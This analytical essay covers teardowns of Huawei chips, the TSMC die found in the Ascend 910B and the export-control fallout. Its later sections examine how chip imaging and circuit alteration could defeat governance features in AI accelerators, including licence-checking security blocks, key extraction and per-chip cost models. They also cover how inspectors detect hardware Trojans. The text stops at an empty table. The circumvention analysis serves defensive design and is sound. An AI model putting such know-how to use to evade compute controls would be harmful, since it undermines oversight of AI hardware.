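On 1 October 2026 Huawei launched the Mate 90 series and this time named the processors openly. The top model has a Kirin 9050 Pro. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) calls it the first mass-produced phone processor to fully use "logic folding", Huawei's term for splitting a circuit across stacked dies. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, said before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). The reviewer Geekerwan has already taken the chip apart, and *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) compares its design to AMD's method of stacking cache memory on a processor.

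Stacking makes density claims easier to misread. Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers and divides by the area of the package they occupy, so a second die can nearly double the figure without any improvement in SMIC's process. By this measure, Huawei plans to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to AMD's MI450X, an AI accelerator due in 2026, and got 460 million. A laboratory can avoid the problem by sectioning each die and measuring its gate pitch and cell height.

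Identifying the manufacturer may become harder. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, on the government's instructions. A licensed factory would aim for the same pitches, cell heights and contact placement, so an analyst who identifies N+3 in a future Huawei chip may not be able to tell which company manufactured it.

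## What teardowns found inside Huawei's AI accelerators

TechInsights identified the maker of the Mate 60 Pro's processor within a week of the phone going on sale. It took about two years to do something similar for the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator that Huawei released in 2022. One reason is that Huawei sells its accelerators to data centres rather than through shops, so an outsider has to find somebody willing to part with one.

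An accelerator is also more complicated than a phone chip. Its package usually holds one or more large compute dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which are thin memory dies piled on top of one another and joined by vertical connections through the silicon. The stacks sit beside the compute dies on a shared base of fine wiring. Each die can come from a different manufacturer, which Huawei's name on the package does not reveal, so the laboratory has to identify each one separately.

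Teardown findings are harder to generalise when samples are scarce, because Huawei may have built accelerators of the same model from different parts. It probably did so with the 910B. American politicians say that Huawei obtained the TSMC dies in question in 2023 and 2024. If so, the 910Bs from 2022 must have contained other dies.

### A TSMC die in the Ascend 910B

In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found that TSMC had made one of the dies in the package. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, according to The Japan Times, and TSMC then notified the US Commerce Department. At about the same time, TSMC stopped shipments to a customer. On 26 October, Freifeld and Potkin (2024) reported in *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* that the customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order from TSMC matched the die in Huawei's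 accelerator.

Matching the die to a customer mattered as much as finding that TSMC had made it, because a TSMC die in a Huawei product could have been old stock. TSMC had legally made chips for the Ascend series until the United States cut Huawei off in September 2020, and the Kirin 9006C in Huawei's laptop had turned out to be old stock. A laboratory can recognise TSMC's process but has no list of its customers. TSMC has that list and the layout of every chip it manufactures, and presumably compared the die with those layouts, though the public accounts don't describe how it made the match.

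Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September of that year. Both statements could be literally true if another company ordered the dies and passed them on. Sophgo denied being that company, saying it had complied with all laws, had never had a business relationship with Huawei, and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report to prove it. Freifeld and Potkin could not determine how the die reached Huawei.

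An order from Sophgo for a large AI chip would have looked plausible. The company is affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin-mining machines, and the two share a co-founder, Micree Zhan. Two months before the teardown became public, a Taiwanese research institute reported that Bitmain wanted to compete with Nvidia and AMD in AI chips.

TSMC conceded in its annual report only that a restricted company might have obtained a chip meant for one of its customers (Taipei Times, 2025). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, went further in a letter to the Commerce Department on 6 August 2026, calling Sophgo a Huawei "front company" that had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The letter's footnotes credit SemiAnalysis for both the $500 million figure and the claim that millions of dies were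 diverted, so the letter does not independently confirm either. It also states that TechInsights found the TSMC die in the newer Ascend 910C in October 2024, but TechInsights did not announce that it had a 910C until August 2025.

Nobody has published shipping records, payment records or testimony that would show who moved the dies to Huawei. Sophgo may well have been a front, and Verdict reported that the US government blacklisted it in January 2025.

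### New duties for chip factories

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or finer to China if customers could use them for AI. On 16 January 2025 the department's export-control bureau, BIS, published a broader measure, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry makes chips that other companies design.

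Until then, a customer could lie to a foundry about what a chip did and who would use it. The rule requires a foundry or packaging company to presume that any logic chip made on a 14 or 16 nm process or finer is a restricted datacenter chip that needs an export licence. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome that presumption. A designer can also apply for approved status, which makes its chips easier to export.

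The foundry rule soon ran into legal trouble because it depended on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, another Biden-era regulation, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote in July 2026 that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of what made it effective. Moolenaar, a Republican, saw an ambiguity that the department should clear up, and said that as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. They disagreed about how serious the gap was, but both wanted to prevent a repeat of the Sophgo case.

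On 19 November 2026 BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption about advanced chips. It also narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is not approved or authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Three days later Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported that TSMC had paused some shipments because foundries could no longer rely on the specifications their customers gave them. The pause threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A die in one AI accelerator has therefore led, two years later, to extra checks on products that have little to do with AI.

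### The penalty TSMC may have to pay

In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed sources, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, so the maximum would be about $1 billion if SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million for the wafers is right.

Some later accounts, such as Notebookcheck's statement that TSMC "got fined $1 billion", are almost certainly wrong to treat the penalty as already imposed. When Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, settled for $252 million in February 2026, Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) called it the second-highest penalty in BIS history. The disk-drive maker Seagate had paid $300 million in 2023, so if TSMC had already been fined $1 billion, the Applied Materials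 penalty would have ranked third. Moolenaar's letter still described the TSMC penalty as "potential" in August 2026.

The department normally begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations, the value of each transaction and how the fine was calculated. The company then has 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. TSMC had faced no official action when that article appeared in April 2025.

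A billion dollars is also near the top of the plausible range. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) gives the value of Seagate's shipments to Huawei, and BIS (2026) gives the value of the sensors and software the German company Bosch supplied to Huawei. The table's last column applies each case's ratio to $500 million of wafers.

| Case | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a share of value | Same share of $500 million |
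|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Over $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% | About $136 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | About $126 million | $252 million | About 200% | About $1 billion |
| Bosch, 2026 | $72 million | $36 million | About 50% | About $250 million |

TSMC reported the problem itself, which regulators usually count in a company's favour. But the Applied Materials case shows that the department is now willing to impose the maximum penalty, and three cases are too few to predict the outcome of a fourth.

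### The Ascend 910C

On 25 August, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, and finished its first analyses. It did not say who had supplied the chip. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the results from multiple samples. TSMC had made the compute dies, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix had made the memory, which was HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

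Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory was apparently in two different samples, according to a Chinese forum's copy of the Bloomberg story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*. If so, a laboratory with only one 910C would have missed one of the suppliers. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 export controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. Their memory could have come from old stock, a distributor or another customer, and the silicon looks the same in each case.

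TSMC replied that the 910C was made with the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". It added that it had since halted production and sales of those chips. A teardown supports part of this. Images can show that two dies share a design and a process, but a die made in 2023 looks like one made from the same masks in 2025. The evidence for the halt in production is in TSMC's own records.

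TSMC's account is plausible, because Huawei seems to have had plenty of dies in stock. Cryptopolitan's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies through an intermediary* (2025) repeats SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) had already said in April that TSMC made nearly 3 million chips matching the design. Neither number comes from a teardown, and the two estimates may not be independent.

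The 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis estimated would be enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, which use two dies each, before subtracting dies that went into 910Bs or failed during packaging. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to reporting summarised by Particle.news. At that rate, the full stock would last about two years and five months. SemiAnalysis's figure of $500 million for the dies implies a price of about $170 each, which is low for the central component of an AI accelerator.

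TechInsights' 2024 discovery came too late to keep these dies from Huawei. It probably prevented further deliveries, but a year later Huawei was still building accelerators with the dies it had already received.

### How deep the published analyses go

The public findings about Ascend chips concern who made the parts. TechInsights' summary of its 910B work lists one analysis of the advanced packaging and another of the package and die. TechInsights describes its first 910C reports as technical analyses of the components. It does not mention circuit extraction in any of these descriptions.

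Teardowns of American accelerators are unlikely to cause a political scandal, because Nvidia and AMD openly name TSMC as their manufacturer. Laboratories can still sell measurements of the process, packaging and memory, along with a cost estimate. Older Nvidia accelerators are easier to find, since owners resell them when they upgrade. Google's are harder to get, because for years Google kept them in its own data centres and rented out time on them.

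Much of this work is private. SemiAnalysis's example of its datacenter work is an optical engine, not an accelerator. A client that pays for a study of a rival's accelerator has good reason to keep the results to itself, so the published reports are a poor guide to how closely anyone has examined these chips.

### China blacklists TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, six days after the 910C findings became public, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List. The listing also covers nine subsidiaries, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*. It bans the companies from trade and investment in China. Ji and Ma's *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs* reported that people and organisations in China may not do business or cooperate with them, and that the ministry specifically prohibited sharing data and sensitive information with them.

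Most of the other companies listed that day were in defence or anti-drone technology. The ministry accused TechInsights and a drone-detection company, Dedrone, of cooperating with Taiwan on military technology, making "malicious remarks" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* attributed the listing mainly to the investigations of Huawei, and the timing supports that. But the ministry had announced new export controls on rare earths the same morning, ahead of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told Ji and Ma that China might be seeking leverage for the meeting, which could also be true.

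The ban still appears to apply. Global Trade Alert gives no revocation date, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists the order as in force. In November 2025, China ended or suspended similar restrictions on American companies it had listed in March and April, but the relief did not extend to the October listings, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 05-Nov-2025* (2025). Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that a listed company can apply for removal.

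The listing did not stop TechInsights from analysing Huawei's products. Within about two months it took apart a Mate 80 Pro Max and identified SMIC's N+3 process in the phone's processor. In November 2026 it was still advertising its 910C reports on *Sales Inquiries and Assistance for the Huawei Ascend 910C* and publishing new teardowns of other companies' products. The order binds people in China, so owners of Huawei products elsewhere can still sell them to TechInsights' laboratory in Ottawa.

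The phones are weak evidence that TechInsights can obtain accelerators, though. Thousands of travellers could carry a Mate 80 out of China, but far fewer people have access to a new Ascend, and those in China now risk punishment for supplying one to TechInsights. The ban also costs TechInsights whatever Chinese chipmakers were paying for its reports. It does not stop people in China from dealing with SemiAnalysis, which is not part of TechInsights.

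### What a teardown can prove about an export violation

An export-control case usually has to show what the goods were, who supplied them, where they went and what the supplier knew. In the 910B case, the teardown showed that a die in a Huawei accelerator came from TSMC. TSMC's records then connected the design to Sophgo. There is still no public documentation of the route from Sophgo to Huawei, or of what TSMC knew or should have suspected when it took the order, and further imaging would not answer either question.

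The teardown was still essential because TSMC, by its own account, did not know that the dies were reaching Huawei until someone found one in a Huawei product, even though it had the records all along. TSMC accepted the finding. If it had disputed the finding, TechInsights might have had to prove that its accelerator was a genuine Huawei product and that nobody had tampered with it, which would have meant disclosing how it obtained the device.

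Teardowns are far less useful against ordinary smuggling. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described their investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of breaking export controls on AI chips. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singaporean officials in June and interviewed its chief executive. The dispute was about where Nvidia's chips had gone, which a teardown could not have shown because a smuggled Nvidia accelerator has the same silicon as a legal one.

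Some rules depend mainly on who made a part, and a teardown can provide most of the evidence needed to tell whether they apply. The US Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies includes SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The department added more than 60 companies to the list in June 2026, shortly before a ban on buying from listed companies took effect. TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) is aimed at defence contractors who need to know whether their equipment contains parts from those companies. A contractor that finds a CXMT die in its equipment has a problem regardless of how the die got there.

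## What chip images give someone attacking a governed accelerator

Teardown firms can image almost any chip they can buy, but paying for images of a governed accelerator does not guarantee that an attacker can remove its limits. Images don't reveal some of a chip's secrets, and even an attacker who understands the chip completely still has to modify it, usually on thousands of units.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an AI accelerator. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as sending data left or right at a junction. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to an authorising body, perhaps a regulator. That body returns a licence, signed with its private key and valid only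 for that number. The block verifies the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls. Old licences don't work because each request carries a new random number.

### Which secrets show up in images

Someone attacking such a chip might be after four different things.

| What the attacker wants | Example in Petrie's design | Do images supply it? |
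|---|---|---|
| Structure | Where the security blocks sit and how many there are | Yes, directly |
| Circuit function | What a block checks before it lets data through | Yes, after circuit extraction and a good deal of interpretation |
| A secret common to every unit | None in the main design; a careless designer might include a master key | Yes, if the designer built it into the wiring |
| A secret unique to one powered device | The random number and the remaining allowance | No |

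A secret shared by every unit is the most dangerous kind, because destroying one chip to read it can expose it for the whole product line. Some memory has its contents set by the wiring pattern, and Torrance and James note that a laboratory can read such memory from photographs of that layer. Petrie puts the authorising body's public key there, but an attacker gains nothing by reading it, because that key can only check licences, not create them.

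Secrets unique to one device are much harder to get from images. All chips of the same design share one layout, so photographs of one chip don't show the key inside another. Delayering also destroys the chip. SRAM and the memory that holds an AI model's weights while the accelerator runs it both lose their data when the power goes off, before the chip is imaged.

A device's own key may sit in permanent memory, which keeps its contents without power. Ordinary images don't usually show the key, but other techniques can sometimes recover it, and Hepp and colleagues include an attack on this kind of memory among the cases they score. Even if the laboratory destroyed the chip in the process, the attacker could use the key to sign false reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises this risk for any copied key. With the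 chip destroyed, though, the false reports would hide only the loss of one accelerator. To hide a working accelerator that has moved to another country, the attacker has to copy its key and leave the chip running.

Specialists also rate the theft of keys as worse than the theft of designs. Hepp and colleagues asked hardware experts to rate the consequences of an attack from 0 (not critical) to 1 (critical). Theft of information held on the device, such as keys or user data, averaged 0.68, and theft of design information, such as a netlist, averaged 0.48. These averages are rough because only about 19 people gave usable answers, and some of them had designed the score, but the order is what one would expect.

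### The encrypted chip that Chipworks read in 2009

A commercial laboratory has extracted secret keys from a protected chip at least once. In 2009 Torrance and James described a project that Chipworks had just finished on a digital chip with built-in encryption. The chip had 12,000 logic gates and a block of permanent memory that held the keys. To understand the chip fully and simulate it, the engineers annotated every wire and transistor, then repeated the work and compared the results to catch mistakes.

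They eventually read the keys, but they had to work on a live chip as well as from images. They then fed signals recorded from the original system into the simulation, and its outputs matched the real chip's, which confirmed that the netlist and the memory contents were right. The encryption turned out to be DES, a standard that the US government had published in the 1970s, so the keys were the only real secret in the chip's undocumented circuitry.

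Nobody could repeat the exercise in the same way on a whole modern accelerator. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Assuming four transistors per gate, it has about 1.7 million times as many gates as the 2009 chip.

But an attacker only has to understand the security block. Petrie estimates that the signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 gates and that a complete block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors. A single block would therefore be smaller than the chip that Chipworks annotated twice. At the H100's density of roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre, it would cover about 0.0004 square millimetres. If one microscope takes five days to photograph every layer of a square millimetre, it would take about three minutes to photograph the block. Preparing the samples and finding the right spot would take far longer.

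Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 transistors are too few, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals shows that protecting a cryptographic circuit takes extra area. This is a fair criticism of Petrie's overhead estimate, but it would not make the block hard to image, since even a block ten times the size would take half an hour.

A paying customer can obtain the layout and logic of a security block, so a designer should assume that a serious attacker has both. How the attacker can use them depends on cost.

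### The cost of unlocking thousands of chips

The cost of unlocking a stock of accelerators is roughly

C = F + N × u,

where F is the one-time cost of understanding the design and finding a way round it, u is the cost of altering each chip, and N is the number of chips. The cost per chip is F ÷ N + u.

If F is $50 million, it comes to $5,000 per chip when spread over 10,000 chips. Accelerators typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, so $5,000 would deter few people who badly wanted them. The table shows the cost per chip for two values of u. All the figures are illustrative.

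| Chips altered | Share of F per chip | Total per chip if u is $100 | Total per chip if u is $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $50,100 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | $5,100 | $25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 | $150 | $20,050 |

An attacker who unlocks many chips can spread the one-time cost of understanding the design across all of them, so the average cost per chip approaches u, the cost of unlocking each additional chip. That average can be almost nothing if u is small, but it never falls below $20,000 if u is $20,000.

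Smartcard certification already makes a similar distinction. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), a guide to rating attacks, gives separate points for identifying an attack and for exploiting it, partly because one person may publish a method that others use. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) shows that the method is in use under the EU's certification scheme, where a product whose best attack scores below 16 gets no rating. Evaluators add the two sets of points but don't multiply the exploitation points by the number of devices attacked. That number is crucial for a governed accelerator, so a good smartcard rating would be little help in judging whether someone could afford to unlock 10,000 chips.

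Imaging mainly affects F, and syndicated reports spread the cost of the images over many buyers. For example, someone studying an accelerator built from the same standard cells as Apple's A19 Pro could buy TechInsights' schematics of those cells. The buyer would still have to extract the security block, interpret it and develop a way around it, so a report covers only part of F.

Even if the market reduced F to zero, the saving in the example would be $5,000 a chip for someone unlocking 10,000 chips, and $50 a chip for someone unlocking a million. The saving would matter far more to a thief who needs only one device. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that compromising one device may be enough to steal sensitive data, whereas escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions. F is nearly the thief's whole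 cost, and cheap images remove part of it. The images might show the thief how to approach a second, working chip, though they would not contain the data.

Industry trends push F in both directions. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes are getting cheaper, and that the tools and methods factories use to find faults in chips also help attackers. Shrinking features and extra metal layers make attacks harder.

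### What determines the cost per chip

The cost u includes the chips that the attacker ruins. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability s and otherwise destroys an accelerator worth P, then each success costs on average

u = c ÷ s + P × (1 − s) ÷ s.

If an accelerator costs $30,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, u is about $4,400 when 90% of attempts succeed and $32,000 when half do. Nearly all of the $32,000 is the cost of destroyed accelerators.

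Petrie's design is meant to make s very small by forcing the attacker to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the ordinary logic beside them. If that takes k separate alterations, each of which succeeds with probability q, then s is qᵏ, provided that the failures are independent. With 5,000 alterations and a 99.9% success rate for each, s is about 0.7% and u is roughly $4.6 million. With a 99.99% success rate, s rises to 61% and u falls to about $21,000. The protection from Petrie's redundancy therefore depends heavily on small differences in q, and no public estimate of q exists for a chip of this kind.

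F and u are not completely separate either, because studying a design can also reduce the work each attack takes. In one experiment that Hepp and colleagues score, researchers used images of a sacrificed chip to decide where to attack a second, working chip. They still had to attack the working chip, but the images made that attack several hundred times faster, so u was much lower.

A flaw in the logic would be worse. If the netlist revealed a mistake that let the owner pass the licence check with ordinary software, u would drop to almost nothing for every chip of that design, and thousands of identical blocks would all have the same mistake. This is probably the most serious way imaging could help an attacker. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip, with different cryptography or none, so that one mistake does not compromise all of them. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest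 formally verifying the most important parts, which means proving mathematically that they behave as specified.

The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. After spending $50 million on F, it would have $95,000 left for each chip. But its backers would also consider smuggled chips without restrictions, older hardware or rented computing. They would stop altering chips once that cost more than the alternatives, possibly well before their money ran out. Petrie and Aarne set a similar standard, that circumvention should cost more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. By that standard, u must be higher when unrestricted chips are harder to get.

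Time, as well as money, limits an attacker. If each alteration occupied a machine for ten hours, 100 machines would need six weeks to alter 10,000 chips and more than 11 years to alter a million. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an accelerator at around three years. A state could buy more machines, but it would need several hundred, and staff to run them, to unlock a million chips before they became obsolete.

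### Which attackers need a laboratory of their own

Writers on AI governance have mostly judged hardware security by who is attacking. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguished three settings. In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In openly adversarial settings, they spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

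CNAS proposed starting with firmware changes, then making chips tamper-evident, and later making them fully tamper-proof. Tamper-evident chips would be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. Two and a half years later, *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still gave the same estimate for protection against states. It noted that FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, was not explicitly designed to protect against nation-state attackers.

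Ansari's taxonomy sorts attackers by resources and assigns specialised failure-analysis laboratories to nation states. Teardown firms run similar laboratories, so anyone with enough money may now have access to a capability that the taxonomy reserves for governments.

| Attackers in Ansari's taxonomy | What Ansari expects of them | What a commercial imaging service adds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting | Mostly attacks on software and licence logic | Little, unless it exposes a flaw in that logic |
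| Well-funded non-state groups | Selected physical attacks on working chips | A map of the security block that they might struggle to make themselves |
| Nation states | Full reverse engineering and alteration of circuits | Convenience, since they could build the laboratory anyway |

A non-state group that can afford a physical attack on an accelerator can also afford to have part of one imaged. SemiAnalysis built its laboratory in only a year and a half, and TechInsights sells circuit extraction as a service. Full reverse engineering of a security block therefore no longer belongs only in the top tier.

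Imaging a circuit is mostly a different problem from altering one. A laboratory can ruin every chip it images, while someone who wants to use the accelerators has to change each one and keep it working. The 2009 project makes the distinction less clear, because a commercial firm worked on a live chip as well as taking images. But the project needed to succeed on only one chip, and the cost of extracting the keys from one small chip is a poor guide to the cost of modifying 10,000 accelerators.

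Reputable firms also limit what they will do. Their legal freedom to analyse a chip's layout does not cover breaking digital locks, and a firm that helped a client defeat a licence check on export-controlled accelerators would probably risk prosecution. It would also risk losing the chipmakers and governments among its customers.

These limits apply much better to alteration than to imaging. Someone planning an attack can buy the same report, with the same images, as a customer comparing products, and the firm may have no way to tell them apart. A group with enough money could also buy microscopes and recruit engineers, as SemiAnalysis did, instead of hiring a reputable firm.

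Imaging could reasonably move down a tier, then, while circuit alteration stays at the top. Ansari argues that even states could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one, and would do better to plant a weakness in a whole production run by corrupting the supply chain. The first claim is less certain than it sounds, because at $20,000 a chip, altering 10,000 chips would cost $200 million, which a state could easily pay. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious. They expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to the problem and develop a systematic process for disabling the protections, but say that its ability to do so at scale depends on the success rate, equipment, time and cost.

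They also think states can probably defeat the best protective enclosures now on sale, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. That cost is u, the most important number in the argument, and nobody outside government seems to know it.

### Designing for an attacker who has the layout

Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows everything about a system except the key. Designers of governed accelerators can likewise assume that an attacker knows the chip's layout, which affects where they put their effort.

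Designers can begin by keeping shared secrets off the chip. In Petrie's main design, the critical secret is the authorising body's private key, which is guarded elsewhere, so imaging the chip would not reveal it. But anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences at almost no cost each, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use it and giving different batches of chips different keys.

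Some secrets have to be on the chip. A device that signs reports needs a private key, and Petrie would add some blocks that rely on stored secrets in case somebody breaks the public-key cryptography. If each secret is unique, an attacker who extracts one has to start again on the next, so the extraction counts toward u instead of F.

Another aim is to make secrets depend on the device staying intact. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several kinds of protection that people often call tamper-proofing. Tamper-resistant designs make an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper-evident designs let an inspector quickly see signs of an attempt. Tamper-respondent designs act when they detect an intrusion, for instance by deleting keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker could defeat, a standard that probably no existing product meets.

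Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on what the feature is for. Petrie and Aarne argue that it is enough when the owner only has to prove what the accelerators have been doing, because tampering with many of them would show up at inspection. It is not enough when the feature has to control what the owner does next, since the prospect of inspectors finding broken seals will not deter a government that has openly left an agreement. To hold against such an owner, the accelerator has to respond to tampering by permanently disabling itself before the attacker gets through.

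If a false alarm permanently disables a chip, even one false alarm per chip per century would destroy 160 accelerators a year in a cluster of 16,000. Enclosures also get in the way of repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run for Meta's Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Operators cannot easily fix a machine they are not allowed to open, but if they are allowed to, they can claim that any opening was for repairs. Heat makes enclosures harder to design, because they must let up to 1,200 watts of heat out of a single chip without letting anything in.

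Detection works best against attackers who want to stay hidden, and it discourages them from altering chips much more than from studying them. A company evading domestic rules cannot alter thousands of accelerators if inspectors might examine any of them. Complete circuit extraction, however, uses up a dozen or more chips, and the company could plausibly report that many as faulty or missing. If the same model is on sale elsewhere, the attacker can buy samples there, and the inspectors will see nothing unusual.

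Designers can also make attackers pay F more than once. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design between chips and fixing known weaknesses in each new generation, which might arrive every two years. If the 10,000 chips in the earlier example used four designs, and each cost $50 million to understand, the share of F would rise from $5,000 to $20,000 a chip. The defenders, however, would have four designs to test and keep free of mistakes.

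The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, takes the assumption of a known layout further than anyone else has. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each accelerator in a secure enclosure with a separate processor, which monitors what goes in and out and can enforce agreed rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its private key. They want the whole design to be open source, so that rival states can check that it contains no back door, and to withstand attacks by those same states. They concede that early versions may fall short on security.

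By contrast, Petrie and Aarne counted four commercial products with the highest rating under the FIPS 140 standard and found little public information about how any of them resists tampering. The products come from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. Some secrecy may help protect an enclosure, because a hidden sensor could surprise an attacker who has only a few samples to practise on. Secrecy helps less with the circuit of a security block, because anyone can have it imaged.

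Hepp and colleagues' experts seem to agree that keeping the design secret has limited value. When they weighted the factors that affect an attack's feasibility, they gave the public availability of design information 0.35, less than half the 0.73 they gave the difficulty of the attack itself.

As a compromise, O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip company publish how the governance feature works and nothing else about the accelerator. This would protect the company's commercial designs, but it would save an attacker part of F. It would save outside reviewers the same amount, and they are less likely to have the money for circuit extraction. A mistake in the licence logic is also much cheaper to fix before the factory makes the chips than after an attacker has found it.

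## Using teardowns to check that a chip matches its declared design

Anyone who relies on a feature built into an accelerator needs to know that the factory built it as designed and added nothing that defeats it. This matters most between rival states. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. If the evidence of compliance comes from the chips, someone has to check that the chips match their declared design.

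An inspector uses the same microscopes as an attacker but starts with the design file, and looks for differences between the chip and the file instead of working out an unknown circuit. However, the inspector has more area to cover than an attacker, who can concentrate on one security block. Confirming that the block is present is fairly quick, but the inspector has to check the whole die to rule out a few extra gates or wires elsewhere that could bypass it.

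### Comparing the images with the design file

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. The fullest public account of a search for hardware Trojans is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. The researchers assumed that the design was trustworthy and that somebody might have altered the chip during manufacture or transport.

A design file gives the position, size and type of every standard cell. Filler cells contain no logic and only close the gaps between other cells, so they are an obvious place to hide an extra circuit. The team milled away the package, etched off the silicon from the back, and photographed from below the lowest layer, where the cells are. This avoids stripping the metal layers one at a time. On a process such as Intel's 18A, which has power wiring on the back, an inspector would have to remove that wiring first.

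Software then had to lay the design over the stitched images, which were rotated, and mirrored because the microscope imaged the chip from behind. Small stitching errors had also turned the rectangle of cells into a slight trapezoid, so the software had to correct the perspective as well as the scale and angle.

Once the picture lined up with the design file, the software cut it into individual cells. Where the file listed a filler cell, the software searched for vias, which only working cells should have. It compared each working cell with a reference picture of another cell of the same type from the same chip, and flagged those that looked different. An analyst has to examine each flagged cell, because the difference may be a real change, a poor image or a speck of dirt.

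### What the 2023 experiment found

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023), the researchers could not insert Trojans into finished chips, so Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctorate, altered the design files instead. The comparison works the same way whether the chip or the file has changed. Each of the four chips differed from its design file at ten random positions. At four of these, the chip had a logic cell where the file listed filler, and at the other six, the file listed a different logic cell. The people searching for the differences did not know their positions.

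| Process | Cells checked | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
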